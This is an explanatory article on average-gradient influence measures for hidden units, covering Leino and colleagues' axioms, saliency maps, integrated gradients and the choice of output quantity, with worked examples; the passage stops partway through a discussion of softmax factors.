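# Average-gradient influence measures for hidden units in neural networks

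## What the measure computes and how it differs from a saliency map

An average-gradient influence measure scores one internal component of a neural network. The score is the rate at which a chosen output changes when that component changes slightly, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. Researchers use these scores to find out which components matter for some behaviour, such as an image classifier's tendency to label pictures "cat". Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, put the measure in its general form and argued for it from axioms. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, used the same kind of average in language models. It introduced the Jacobian lens, which averages derivatives over a thousand prompts to find the words that a model's internal state disposes it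 to produce.

### Units, gradients and ablation

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and returns other numbers, such as a score for each possible label. It does this through a series of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. Each number in a hidden layer is the value of a hidden unit, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights only to make the final output fit the examples, so nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit should stand for. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* describes hidden units as features that nobody observes directly but that help with prediction. In an image classifier, a hidden unit is typically a neuron.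 In a language model, it may be one entry of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

The partial derivative of an output with respect to a unit is the rate at which the output changes when the unit changes slightly and the other units in its layer stay fixed. If the derivative is 3, raising the unit by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. If it is negative, raising the unit slightly lowers the output. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per unit. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network, so the gradient takes little compute even for layers with thousands of units.

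Ablation is a coarser way to probe a unit. The experimenter sets the unit to a fixed value, such as zero or its mean, runs the rest of the network and measures how much the output changes. The result can differ from the derivative for the same unit on the same input, because a derivative describes the effect of a very small change and ablation may make a large one.

### The definition

To define the influence of a hidden unit, cut the network at the layer that contains it. Let h be the part below the cut, which turns an input x into the list of hidden values z = h(x), and let g be the part above it, which turns z into a single number. The whole computation is then f(x) = g(h(x)). Leino and colleagues name such a split a slice. The single number is the quantity of interest: it might be the network's score for "cat", or any other differentiable function of the output. Finally, let P be a probability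 distribution over inputs, the distribution of interest. Then:

**influence of unit j = the average, over inputs x drawn from P, of ∂g/∂zⱼ taken at z = h(x)**

To compute the measure on a sample of n inputs, one runs each input through the network, takes the derivative of the quantity of interest with respect to every unit in the layer, and averages the n derivatives for each unit.

The measure differentiates g, the part of the network above the cut, so only that part determines how the output responds to the unit. The part below the cut sets the values of all the units for each input, which determines where the derivative is taken. The measure takes the derivative on each input and then averages the results. Taking the derivative once, at the average hidden values, generally gives a different number. For example, many networks use a function that leaves positive values unchanged and turns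 negative values into zero. If this function receives −1 on one input and 3 on another, its slopes are 0 and 1, which average to ½, but its slope at the average value of 1 is 1.

Someone who computes an influence therefore has three choices to make:

| Choice | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer (the slice) | Which parts of the network should receive the scores? | The units of one fully connected layer |
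| Quantity of interest | Which behaviour needs explaining? | The "cat" score, or the "cat" score minus the "dog" score |
| Distribution of interest | Across which inputs? | One image, all cat images, or a whole dataset |

The examples of quantities and distributions come from Leino and colleagues, and they show that the same formula can be used to answer different questions. Derivatives of the "cat" score show what makes the network favour "cat" at all, while derivatives of the difference between the "cat" and "dog" scores show what makes it favour "cat" over "dog". Averaging over cat images identifies units that matter for that class, and averaging over the whole dataset identifies those that matter in general. So it makes little sense to speak of "the influence of unit 212" without specifying the layer, quantity and distribution.

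The word "influence" also has an unrelated use in machine learning. Influence functions, the subject of *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimate how a model's parameters, and through them its outputs, would change if a given sequence were added to the training set. They score training examples, while the measure defined here scores hidden units of a trained network.

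### A network with two hidden units

A very small case shows how the average behaves. Suppose the layer at the cut has two units, z₁ and z₂, and the part of the network above it computes

g(z) = 3z₁ − z₁z₂

The product makes each unit's effect depend on the other's value, as is common in real networks. The derivative is 3 − z₂ with respect to z₁ and −z₁ with respect to z₂. Suppose the distribution of interest consists of three equally likely inputs, A, B and C, for which the lower part of the network produces the hidden values below.

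| Input | (z₁, z₂) | g(z) | ∂g/∂z₁ | ∂g/∂z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (2, 4) | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | | | 1 | −4/3 |

The influence of z₁ is 1 and the influence of z₂ is −4/3, so z₂ ranks first by absolute score when we average over all three inputs. But z₁ ranks first on input A alone (3 against 1), the units tie on input B, and z₂ ranks first on input C (2 against 1). The ranking from input A and the ranking from the average are both correct, because they use different distributions of interest.

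The reversal occurs because the derivative for z₁, 3 − z₂, falls as z₂ rises from 0 to 4, reaching zero at z₂ = 3 and then turning negative. On input A, raising z₁ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 3 to 3.3. On input C, raising z₁ from 2 to 2.1 lowers it from −2 to −2.1. The positive and negative derivatives for z₁ partly cancel in the average of 1, whereas the derivatives for z₂ all have the same sign, so none cancel.

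Input A also shows that a derivative and an ablation can give different results. On this input z₂ is already zero, so setting it to zero does not change the output. The output's derivative with respect to z₂ is −1, however, so the output would fall if z₂ increased slightly. The two results are consistent because the ablation compares z₂'s current value with zero, while the derivative measures the effect of a small change from the current value.

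### The saliency map as a special case

The saliency map is older and much better known. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) motivated it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The size of a pixel's weight measures how much that pixel matters, and the weight is the same for every image. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but near any given image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels at that image. Simonyan and colleagues computed these derivatives with one backward pass, took their absolute values, kept the largest across the colour channels at each pixel and displayed the result as an image. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the class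 score most, and they can be expected to lie on the object.

A saliency map is the case of the definition above in which the cut is at the input. The lower part h then leaves the input unchanged, the units are the pixels, and g is the whole network. The distribution of interest puts all its probability on one image, so the average has a single term. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its input features, gives saliency in both a signed and an absolute form. Only the signed form is an influence in the sense used here. The distinction hardly matters for one image, since the signs can be dropped afterwards, but it matters for an average over several images because the average of absolute values is in general not the absolute value of the average.

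An averaged hidden-unit score differs from a saliency map in two ways. It takes derivatives with respect to hidden units instead of the input, and it averages them over many inputs instead of using one. Either change can be made alone. One can take derivatives with respect to hidden units on a single image, or average pixel derivatives over a thousand images, though averaging pixel derivatives is usually a bad idea for reasons given below. *Attribution Parameterization*, part of the documentation for the open-source explanation library TruLens, also treats the two as separate settings, with the input layer and a single point as the defaults.

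Widening the distribution changes what the measure describes. An applicant who wants to know why a model refused her loan needs the derivatives at her own application, while an auditor who wants to know what the model relies on across all applicants needs an average. The auditor can't be certain that the average holds for any one applicant. In the two-unit network, the influence of z₁ is 1, which matches its derivative on input B but is too small for A and has the wrong sign for C. The influence of z₂, −4/3, does not match its derivative on any of the three inputs. The mean also does not determine the individual derivatives, since 1, 1 and 1 for z₁ would give the same mean as 3, 1 and −1.

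A derivative from one input, in turn, cannot show a unit's general influence, because it also reflects other features of that input. This is the usual reason for averaging. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes this point about its Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives that link an intermediate layer of a language model to the final one. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with the way that prompt uses the concept. Averaging over many prompts and token positions is meant to isolate the general disposition. In the small example, the derivative of 3 for z₁ on input A likewise depends on z₂ happening to be zero there.

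Derivatives can also be summarised by how often they are positive. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, which takes derivatives along a direction in a hidden layer that stands for a human concept, such as stripes, and reports the fraction of a class's inputs on which the derivative is positive. If the direction is the axis of one unit, this fraction over inputs A, B and C is 2/3 for z₁ and 0 for z₂. It shows how consistent the sign is but discards the size of each effect, so derivatives of 3 and 0.003 count equally.

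Programs that share a name can compute different things. In Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch models, the InternalInfluence method averages a hidden unit's derivatives along the straight line from a baseline, by default an input of all zeros, to one given input. The points on that line are a legitimate distribution of interest, but the result applies to that single input and not to a population. The class of the same name in TruLens' *Attribution Methods* accepts a slice, a quantity and a distribution as parameters. By default, it also multiplies each derivative by the unit's activation, which turns an influence into an attribution, a share of credit for the output.

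### Why pixels average badly

Averaging saliency maps without examining the hidden layers is a problematic way to learn what a network does in general, because a pixel is only a position in the image grid. The same position can hold a cat's ear in one photograph and carpet in the next.

Averaging saliency maps over many images can hide what a network responds to. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, a hidden unit z equals the brightness of the brightest pixel, and the output is 2z. On any image with a single brightest pixel, the derivative of the output is 2 with respect to that pixel and 0 with respect to the other 99. If the brightest pixel is equally likely to be anywhere, the average derivative over many images approaches 0.02 at every pixel. The averaged map is then a uniform grey, which gives no sign that the network responds to a bright spot. The derivative with respect to z is 2 on every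 image, so its average is also 2.

Watermarks are a realistic example of this. A classifier may learn to recognise a class by a watermark that appears on many of its training images, and a saliency map for one such image can reveal the shortcut. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) points out that averaging the maps over many images would hide the shortcut if the watermark's position varies, because the average blurs the positions together. Varying positions can also be a problem for more elaborate ways of combining maps. According to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), SpRAy, a method that clusters similar saliency maps, would probably split one watermark into several clusters by position.

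People can also have difficulty generalizing from saliency maps they view one at a time. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, found that the maps helped participants notice features, but it describes applying that knowledge to new images, where the features appear at other scales and angles, as very challenging. The paper recommends adding a global measure of how sensitive a class prediction is to the presence of a feature. An averaged derivative at a hidden unit is roughly such a measure, provided that the unit tracks the feature.

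Averaging input derivatives makes sense when each coordinate keeps its meaning from one input to the next. In a table of loan applications, for example, the "income" column means income in every row. The same holds for *NLP4Neuro* (2025), which used a language model to predict the movement of an animal's tail from recordings of its neurons. Each input coordinate there is the same biological neuron in every frame, so the study could average a gradient-based score over the whole recording to get one number per neuron. The score was the absolute value of the derivative times the input, not the plain derivative.

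Hidden units often keep the same meaning across images better than pixels do, which is why Leino and colleagues measure influence inside the network. A learned concept can appear in the pixels in many different ways, so the influence of any one pixel varies widely between images, while a unit that responds to the concept can respond to all of them. *Less is More* (2024) takes a similar approach to comparing explanations across images of a class. Because the explanation maps for two images still carry each image's spatial layout, it relates the maps to the scores of individual neurons and compares them at that level.

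Hidden units do not always have this advantage over pixels. A convolutional layer applies the same small detector at every position of the image, and each unit belongs to one detector at one position, so it shares some of the pixel's problem. Averaging is also less informative for a unit that responds to several unrelated patterns, because the average combines cases with little in common. Whether averaging works well therefore needs to be checked for each layer. In the image classifier that Leino and colleagues tested, ranking hidden units by class averages worked nearly as well as ranking them separately for each image, which was not true of pixels.

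## Which axioms lead to the average derivative

A measure of influence could use the median derivative instead of the mean, average the absolute values of the derivatives, or record how the output changes when each unit is raised by 1. Leino and colleagues defend the average derivative by listing axioms, which are properties that a measure of influence ought to have, and proving that only one formula satisfies them all. Their argument therefore depends on whether the axioms are reasonable. The proof for inputs is short and correct. The theorem for hidden units is false as stated because it omits assumptions that its proof uses, but adding them makes it true.

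### Origins in game theory and cost sharing

Arguments of this kind come from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members earn together. A cooperative game gives a value v(S) to every subset S of the players, such as the revenue those players could earn without the others. The marginal contribution of player i to S is the value she adds by joining, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Lloyd Shapley proposed paying each player the average of her marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players could join, and he proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms. The axioms require that players with identical effects receive equal payments, that a player who never adds anything receives nothing, that the payments sum to the value of the whole group, and that each player's payment in the sum of two games equals the sum of her payments in the two games. H. P.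 Young later derived the same rule without the last axiom, additivity, using instead the principle of marginality, that a player's payment should depend only on her own marginal contributions.

In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick use these ideas to score the inputs of a machine learning model. They replace one input with a random value and record the change in a quantity of interest, a term Leino and colleagues kept. In their example, a moving company's hiring model approves 20% of women. Randomising weight-lifting ability raises that figure, but randomising gender does not change it, so the model relies on lifting ability and not on gender, although the two are correlated. Sometimes the output changes only if two inputs change together, so they also randomise sets of inputs and combine the results with the Shapley value.

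Datta and Sen had earlier preferred Young's approach to Shapley's own axioms for justifying the Shapley value. They argued that additivity would imply that multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant multiplies every score by the same constant, which they found hard to justify. They also co-wrote the 2018 paper, and the average derivative has the property they had objected to, since doubling a function doubles all its derivatives. The objection matters little for a ranking, because all the scores grow by the same factor.

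Derivatives come in when the thing to be divided depends on continuous amounts. Suppose a firm's total cost C(q) depends on the quantities q = (q₁, …, qₙ) of its products. The counterpart of a marginal contribution is then the marginal cost ∂C/∂qᵢ, the rate at which total cost rises with the output of product i. A method due to Robert Aumann and Shapley sets the unit price of product i at the average of its marginal cost as all production rises in proportion from zero to q:

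pᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂qᵢ(tq) dt

If producing q units of a product costs q², the marginal cost rises from 0 to 20 over the first 10 units and averages 10. Charging 10 per unit therefore recovers the total cost of 100, while charging the marginal cost at q = 10, which is 20, recovers twice that. Both prices are average derivatives in the sense defined earlier. The first, the Aumann–Shapley price, averages uniformly over the line from 0 to q, and the second, the marginal-cost price, puts all the probability on q. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, gave axioms for a family of pricing rules that contains both and showed that requiring prices to cover costs leaves only the Aumann–Shapley prices. Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, derived the same prices from incentives. He argued that if a product's marginal cost falls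 at every level of production, its price per unit should fall too, and the Aumann–Shapley method is the only symmetric one with this property.

### Three axioms for inputs

Leino and colleagues begin with a cut at the input, so that the network is a single function f of inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Let χᵢ(f, P) be the score of input i for the function f and distribution of interest P. The axioms restrict the possible formulas for χ.

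Linear agreement covers the functions for which influence is least controversial. If f(x) = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ, then for every P

χᵢ(f, P) = αᵢ

Raising xᵢ by 1 raises the output of such a function by αᵢ whatever the other inputs are, so αᵢ is a natural score for xᵢ.

Distributional marginality adapts Young's principle to functions that have derivatives. Let X be an input drawn at random from P. The axiom is:

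if P(∂f₁/∂xᵢ(X) = ∂f₂/∂xᵢ(X)) = 1, then χᵢ(f₁, P) = χᵢ(f₂, P)

Suppose two loan models respond to income at the same rate for every applicant who can occur under P. Income must then have the same score in both models, even if they treat age differently or respond to income differently for applicants who never occur. Leino and colleagues want the score to ignore such applicants because a deep network behaves unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data.

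Distribution linearity says how scores combine when one distribution is a mixture of others. If P is a mixture of distributions P_a with weights w(a), then

χᵢ(f, P) = ∫ w(a) χᵢ(f, P_a) da

For a dataset that is 70% cats and 30% dogs, the score over the whole dataset must be 0.7 times the score over cats plus 0.3 times the score over dogs, so rare kinds of input carry little weight in it.

### The proof for inputs

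Theorem 1 of the paper is that only the average derivative satisfies these three axioms. The proof first finds the score for a single input and then extends it to a distribution of inputs.

For any input a, let P_a be the point mass at a, and let c be the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at a. The linear function f*(x) = c·xᵢ has score c by linear agreement. Its derivative with respect to xᵢ is c everywhere, so it matches the derivative of f at a. Since a is the only input that can occur under P_a, f and f* have the same score by distributional marginality. Hence χᵢ(f, P_a) = c.

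Any distribution P is a mixture of point masses in which the mass at a has weight P(a). Distribution linearity then gives

χᵢ(f, P) = ∫ P(a) ∂f/∂xᵢ(a) da

which is the average derivative. The published proof stops here, having shown that no other formula is possible. The average derivative does satisfy the axioms, as one can check directly. The derivative of a linear function is αᵢ everywhere and so averages αᵢ, derivatives that agree wherever P has probability have the same average, and the average over a mixture is the weighted average of the averages.

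We can apply these steps to the two-unit network from the previous section by treating z₁ and z₂ as the inputs of g(z) = 3z₁ − z₁z₂. The derivative of g with respect to z₁ is 3 on input A, 1 on B and −1 on C, so we compare g with the linear functions 3z₁, z₁ and −z₁. By linear agreement, the influence of z₁ in these functions is 3, 1 and −1. By distributional marginality, z₁ has the same influence in g on each input taken separately. Distribution linearity then weights each of these values by ⅓, and their sum is 1, the influence found before.

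### Which formulas the axioms exclude

None of the three axioms is redundant, because each excludes at least one formula that the other two allow. The table covers the average derivative and five alternatives. The support of P is roughly the set of inputs that can occur under P.

| Formula | Linear agreement | Distributional marginality | Distribution linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average derivative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
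| Average absolute derivative | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average of derivative times input | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median derivative | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average effect of raising the input by 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Derivative at the average input | Yes | Not if that input is outside the support | No |

For f(x) = −2x₁, linear agreement requires a score of −2. The average absolute derivative is 2, and TCAV's summary, the fraction of inputs with a positive derivative, is 0. The average of derivative times input is −2 times the mean of x₁, which equals −2 only if that mean is 1. Requiring linear agreement means choosing to measure signed sensitivity. Someone who cares only about the size of an effect may prefer |αᵢ| instead, and someone who wants to divide up credit for the output may prefer αᵢxᵢ.

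The median derivative satisfies linear agreement because a linear function has the same derivative everywhere, and it satisfies distributional marginality because it uses only derivatives at inputs that occur. However, it violates distribution linearity. In the two-unit network, the derivatives for z₂ at the three point masses are −1, −1 and −2. When the point masses are weighted equally, distribution linearity requires an influence of −4/3, but the median is −1.

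Raising an input by 1 gives the right answer for any linear function, and its effects can be averaged over a mixture, but it fails distributional marginality. For example, let f₁ be the function from the previous section that replaces negative values with zero, let f₂ be zero everywhere, and let x = −0.5 be the only input that occurs. Both functions have derivative 0 at −0.5, so the axiom requires equal scores. But raising the input to 0.5 changes f₁ by 0.5 and leaves f₂ at zero. Some researchers would count this against the axiom, since a moderate increase in the input does change f₁, while f₂ is constant.

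The random replacement that Datta and colleagues used also depends on changes of finite size, so the axioms exclude it. For one applicant and a linear function, it gives αᵢ times the difference between the applicant's xᵢ and the population mean of xᵢ, which also violates linear agreement. The 2018 axioms therefore do not extend the earlier measure to hidden units, although both draw on game theory.

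The average derivative can differ, even in sign, from the derivative at the average input, though the two are easy to confuse. They coincide in the two-unit network because the derivatives of g are linear functions of z₁ and z₂. At the average hidden values, (4/3, 2), the derivatives are 1 and −4/3. Suppose we add to g the term 3z₁³ − 13.5z₁² + 18z₁, whose derivative is 9(z₁ − 1)(z₁ − 2). That derivative is zero at z₁ = 1 and z₁ = 2, the only values of z₁ on inputs A, B and C, so the average derivative with respect to z₁ is still 1. At z₁ = 4/3, however, the extra term has slope −2, so the derivative at the average input falls from 1 to −1. Distributional marginality rules out this dependence on the function's behaviour at a point that never occurs.

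Distribution linearity rules out using the derivative at the average input, even when that input occurs. For f(x) = x³ with inputs 0, 1 and 2 equally likely, the derivatives are 0, 3 and 12. Distribution linearity requires their average, which is 5, but the derivative at the average input of 1 is 3.

### Two axioms for hidden units

Leino and colleagues add two axioms to address problems that hidden units raise and inputs do not. The first problem is that the same unit can appear in many slices of a network. The second is that a unit's value is a function of the inputs, so it cannot vary independently of them in the data.

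Slice invariance deals with the choice of slice. Two slices s₁ = ⟨g₁, h₁⟩ and s₂ = ⟨g₂, h₂⟩ of the same network are j-equivalent if, for every input x and every number t,

h₁(x)ⱼ = h₂(x)ⱼ and g₁(h₁(x) with entry j set to t) = g₂(h₂(x) with entry j set to t)

The axiom requires unit j to have the same score in both slices if it has the same value on every input in both and overwriting it with any other value has the same effect on the output. For example, we could replace z₂ with w = 2z₂ in the two-unit network and rewrite the upper part as 3z₁ − z₁w/2. The derivative with respect to z₁ is then 3 − w/2, which equals 3 − z₂, so the influence of z₁ does not change. The axiom does not apply to the rescaled unit, because w and z₂ have different values, and that unit's influence halves from −4/3 to −2/3.

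A stricter axiom is common for inputs, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) calls implementation invariance. It requires inputs to get the same scores in any two networks that compute the same function. This axiom cannot apply unchanged to hidden units, because they are part of how a network computes its function. Slice invariance keeps the part that still makes sense for hidden units by requiring a unit's score to depend only on how the input determines the unit and how the unit affects the output.

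Preprocessing links the scores of hidden units to those of inputs. Suppose that one input is always an exact function of the others, so that P(Xᵢ = hᵢ(X₋ᵢ)) = 1, where X₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except i. Let f₁ be a model that receives every input. Let f₂(x₋ᵢ) = f₁(x₋ᵢ, hᵢ(x₋ᵢ)) be a model that receives only the others and computes the missing one in a hidden unit. Then

χᵢ(f₁, P) = χᵢˢ(f₂, P)

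where s is the slice of f₂ that exposes the hidden unit. A loan model might take both monthly and annual income, for instance, with annual income always twelve times monthly income. A second model could take monthly income alone, multiply it by twelve internally and then proceed in the same way. Annual income must have the same score as an input of the first model and as a hidden unit of the second.

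### A gap in the theorem for hidden units

Contrary to Theorem 2 of the paper, the average derivative is not the only measure that satisfies slice invariance and preprocessing. A measure that scores every input and every hidden unit zero also satisfies both, because it gives equal scores to equivalent slices, and to an input and the hidden unit that replaces it. The average absolute derivative is a less trivial counterexample. In j-equivalent slices, the derivatives with respect to unit j agree on each input, so their absolute values do too. Preprocessing holds for the same reason.

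The proof shows where the missing assumptions enter. It starts from any slice ⟨g, h⟩ and builds a new one that passes on the whole input along with the value of unit j:

h′(x) = (x, hⱼ(x)) and g′(x, t) = g(h(x) with entry j set to t)

The old and new slices are j-equivalent, so by slice invariance unit j has the same score in both. We can treat g′ as a separate model with t as an extra input. In the data, t always equals hⱼ(x), so by the preprocessing axiom the hidden unit has the same score as the input t in g′. That score is the average of ∂g′/∂t, which equals the average of ∂g/∂zⱼ at h(x).

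Leino and colleagues support this last step with a lemma showing that averaging over inputs gives the same result as averaging over the hidden values they produce. But the lemma already uses the average derivative as the score of an input. That formula comes from Theorem 1, which depends on linear agreement, distributional marginality and distribution linearity. All five axioms together therefore single out the average derivative. Slice invariance and preprocessing only carry a measure over from inputs to hidden units, whichever measure one has chosen for inputs.

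### How much the axioms assume

A uniqueness theorem is most persuasive when its axioms are much weaker than its conclusion, but here they are only a little weaker. Under a point mass at a, distributional marginality gives the same score to any two functions with the same derivative at a. The score on a single input can then depend only on the derivative there, and perhaps on a itself. Someone who doubts that infinitesimal changes are the right thing to measure should therefore reject this axiom, and the rest of the proof contains no separate argument for derivatives.

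Once the score on each input depends only on the local derivative, distribution linearity makes the score over P an average of the scores on individual inputs. Together, these two axioms allow exactly the formulas that average φ(∂f/∂xᵢ(x), x) over P, where φ can be any function that has an average. For example, φ can give the absolute derivative, the squared derivative, or the derivative times the input. Linear agreement then requires φ(c, x) = c, so the score is the average of the derivative itself.

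Distributional marginality is logically stronger than Young's principle, although Leino and colleagues describe it as a weaker form. Young's principle, put in terms of derivatives, requires equal scores when two functions have the same derivative at every possible input, while distributional marginality requires them whenever the derivatives agree on the inputs that occur. More pairs of functions meet the second condition, so distributional marginality rules out more measures. Leino and colleagues note later in the paper that it implies ordinary marginality.

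The theorem needs the stronger version of Young's principle. The effect of raising xᵢ by 1 equals the derivative averaged along the step from xᵢ to xᵢ + 1, so if two functions have the same derivative everywhere, the step has the same effect on both. The average effect of a unit increase therefore satisfies the ordinary version of the principle, along with linear agreement and distribution linearity. If the paper had assumed only the ordinary version, at least two formulas would have satisfied the axioms instead of one. The stronger version rules out the unit-increase formula by disregarding derivatives at points outside the data. Even then, a derivative at a data point can depend on how the network behaves in directions in which the data never vary.

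The ordinary principle has a better justification than the distributional one. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) derives it from two simpler axioms, for methods that compare an input with a baseline. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of functions to be the weighted sum of their scores, and the dummy axiom gives a score of zero to an input that never affects the output. If F and G have the same derivative with respect to xᵢ everywhere, then F − G does not vary with xᵢ. The dummy axiom therefore gives xᵢ a score of zero in F − G, and by linearity its scores in F and G are equal. If the derivatives agree only on the data, F − G may still vary with xᵢ elsewhere, so the dummy axiom does not apply. The two axioms therefore support scoring inputs by their derivatives, but not using only the derivatives at data points.

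### Other axioms and other measures

The best-known rival with an axiomatic defence is integrated gradients, a method for scoring input features that applies the Aumann–Shapley formula to neural networks. Given an input x and a baseline x′, it computes

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The integral is the influence of input i when the distribution of interest is uniform on the line from x′ to x. Multiplying by xᵢ − x′ᵢ turns it into an attribution.

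Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that, for smooth functions, integrated gradients is the only baseline method that satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom, completeness (the attributions sum to the output's change from the baseline) and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity comes from Young's work on costs and applies to an input i of one function F and an input j of another function G. If the derivative of F with respect to xᵢ never exceeds the derivative of G with respect to xⱼ in the box between the baseline x′ and x, then the score of i per unit of change in xᵢ must not exceed the score of j per unit of change in xⱼ. For integrated gradients, this score per unit is the average derivative along the line from x′ to x.

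Two different sets of axioms lead to an average of derivatives, but they differ in whether they fix the distribution. Leino and colleagues let the researcher choose it, and their axioms don't determine which choice is best. The axioms that characterise integrated gradients imply a uniform distribution on the line between the baseline and the input, but this result concerns one input and one baseline and cannot describe a population of inputs.

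The measures also respond differently to a change of units. If a model's temperature input changes from Fahrenheit to Celsius, with the rest of the model adjusted to match, integrated gradients gives the same attribution. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call this property affine scale invariance. Aumann–Shapley prices have a similar property, rescaling invariance. *Cost sharing*, a paper on nondifferentiable cost functions, lists it among five properties that uniquely determine those prices when costs are differentiable. An average derivative becomes 1.8 times as large after the change to Celsius, because a degree Celsius is 1.8 times as big as a degree Fahrenheit. Linear agreement makes this unavoidable, since the coefficient of a linear function changes with the units of its input.

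The original uniqueness claim for integrated gradients was wrong, and the mistake resembles the one in Theorem 2. The paper that introduced the method claimed that only path methods, which add up derivatives along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. It took this result from cost-sharing theory. Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out that the cost-sharing theorem covers only costs that never fall as demand rises and cost shares that are never negative. Neural networks meet neither condition, and without them the axioms also allow paths that double back.

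Such a path can give an input a negative score even when raising that input never lowers the output. For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). On this square, F never falls when either input rises. One such path starts at the baseline, raises x₁ to 1 and then x₂ to 1, lowers x₁ to 0 and then x₂ to 0, and raises x₁ and x₂ to 1 again in the same order. Crediting each change in F to the input that was moving gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2, which sum to 1 as completeness requires. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when the function never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. The axioms then lead to averages over paths on which no input reverses direction.

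This repair is harder to apply inside a network. As the input moves along a straight line, the value of a hidden unit may rise and then fall, so the path through the hidden layer can double back. Conductance, a hidden-unit score derived from integrated gradients, follows such paths, and Lundstrom and colleagues take that as a sign that they are useful. Their criticism does not affect Theorem 1, whose proof uses no result from economics and works for both positive and negative derivatives.

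Other axioms can lead to formulas without derivatives. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, assume that the analyst has a labelled dataset but cannot query the model. One of their axioms is that if old age is supposed to explain a rejected loan, an older applicant who was also rejected should strengthen the explanation, and an older applicant who was accepted should weaken it. Another is that features should have no influence on average when the labels are random. With four further axioms, the score of a data point x must be a weighted sum of the differences y − x over the other points y. Each weight depends on the distance between x and y, and the term is added if their labels agree and subtracted if they do not. They do not believe that any set of axioms is "universally correct". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn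 likewise think a single best attribution method is unlikely, and note that in cost sharing no method can have every desirable property.

Uniqueness also doesn't guarantee useful scores on real data. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015) derived a unique influence measure for classified data and reported that it behaved well in experiments. The measure compares data points that differ in a single feature. Sliwinski and colleagues recount that later work found it could give features zero influence on real datasets, where such pairs may be missing.

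## Choosing the output quantity

The axioms determine how to average the derivatives of a quantity of interest, but the analyst has to choose the quantity. Differentiating a "cat" score can rank hidden units differently than differentiating a "cat" probability.

In a classifier, most candidates for the quantity come from the last step of the computation. The network first produces one unbounded score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits a₁, …, aₙ into probabilities that sum to 1:

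pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ))

| Quantity | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | aᵢ | What raises the raw score for "cat"? |
| Probability | pᵢ | What changes the probability of "cat"? |
| Log-probability | log pᵢ | What changes that probability in percentage terms? |
| Log-odds | log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) | What favours "cat" over all other classes together? |
| Loss | −log p of the correct class | What makes the network's errors worse? |
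| Logit difference | aᵢ − aₖ | What favours "cat" over "dog"? |
| A unit in a higher layer | its activation | What drives that unit? |

### How the softmax weights the inputs

Let p be the probability of one class, a its logit, and R the sum of the exponentials of the other logits, so that p = eᵃ/(eᵃ + R). Changing a leaves R fixed, and the quotient rule gives

∂p/∂a = eᵃR/(eᵃ + R)² = p(1 − p)

The derivative of a sigmoid output p with respect to its logit is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, about 25 times smaller. When p is close to 0 or 1, even a useful change in the logit barely changes the probability.

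A hidden unit usually affects many logits at once. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the chain rule for this case, and their result can be rearranged as

∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × [∂aᵢ/∂zⱼ − the weighted average of ∂aₖ/∂zⱼ over the other classes k]

where class k has weight pₖ/(1 − pᵢ), so likelier rivals count for more. The bracket is exactly the derivative of the log-odds. The derivative of the log-probability is the same bracket times 1 − pᵢ. The three quantities therefore differ only in the factor in front:

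| Probability of the class | Factor for log-odds | Factor for log-probability | Factor for probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

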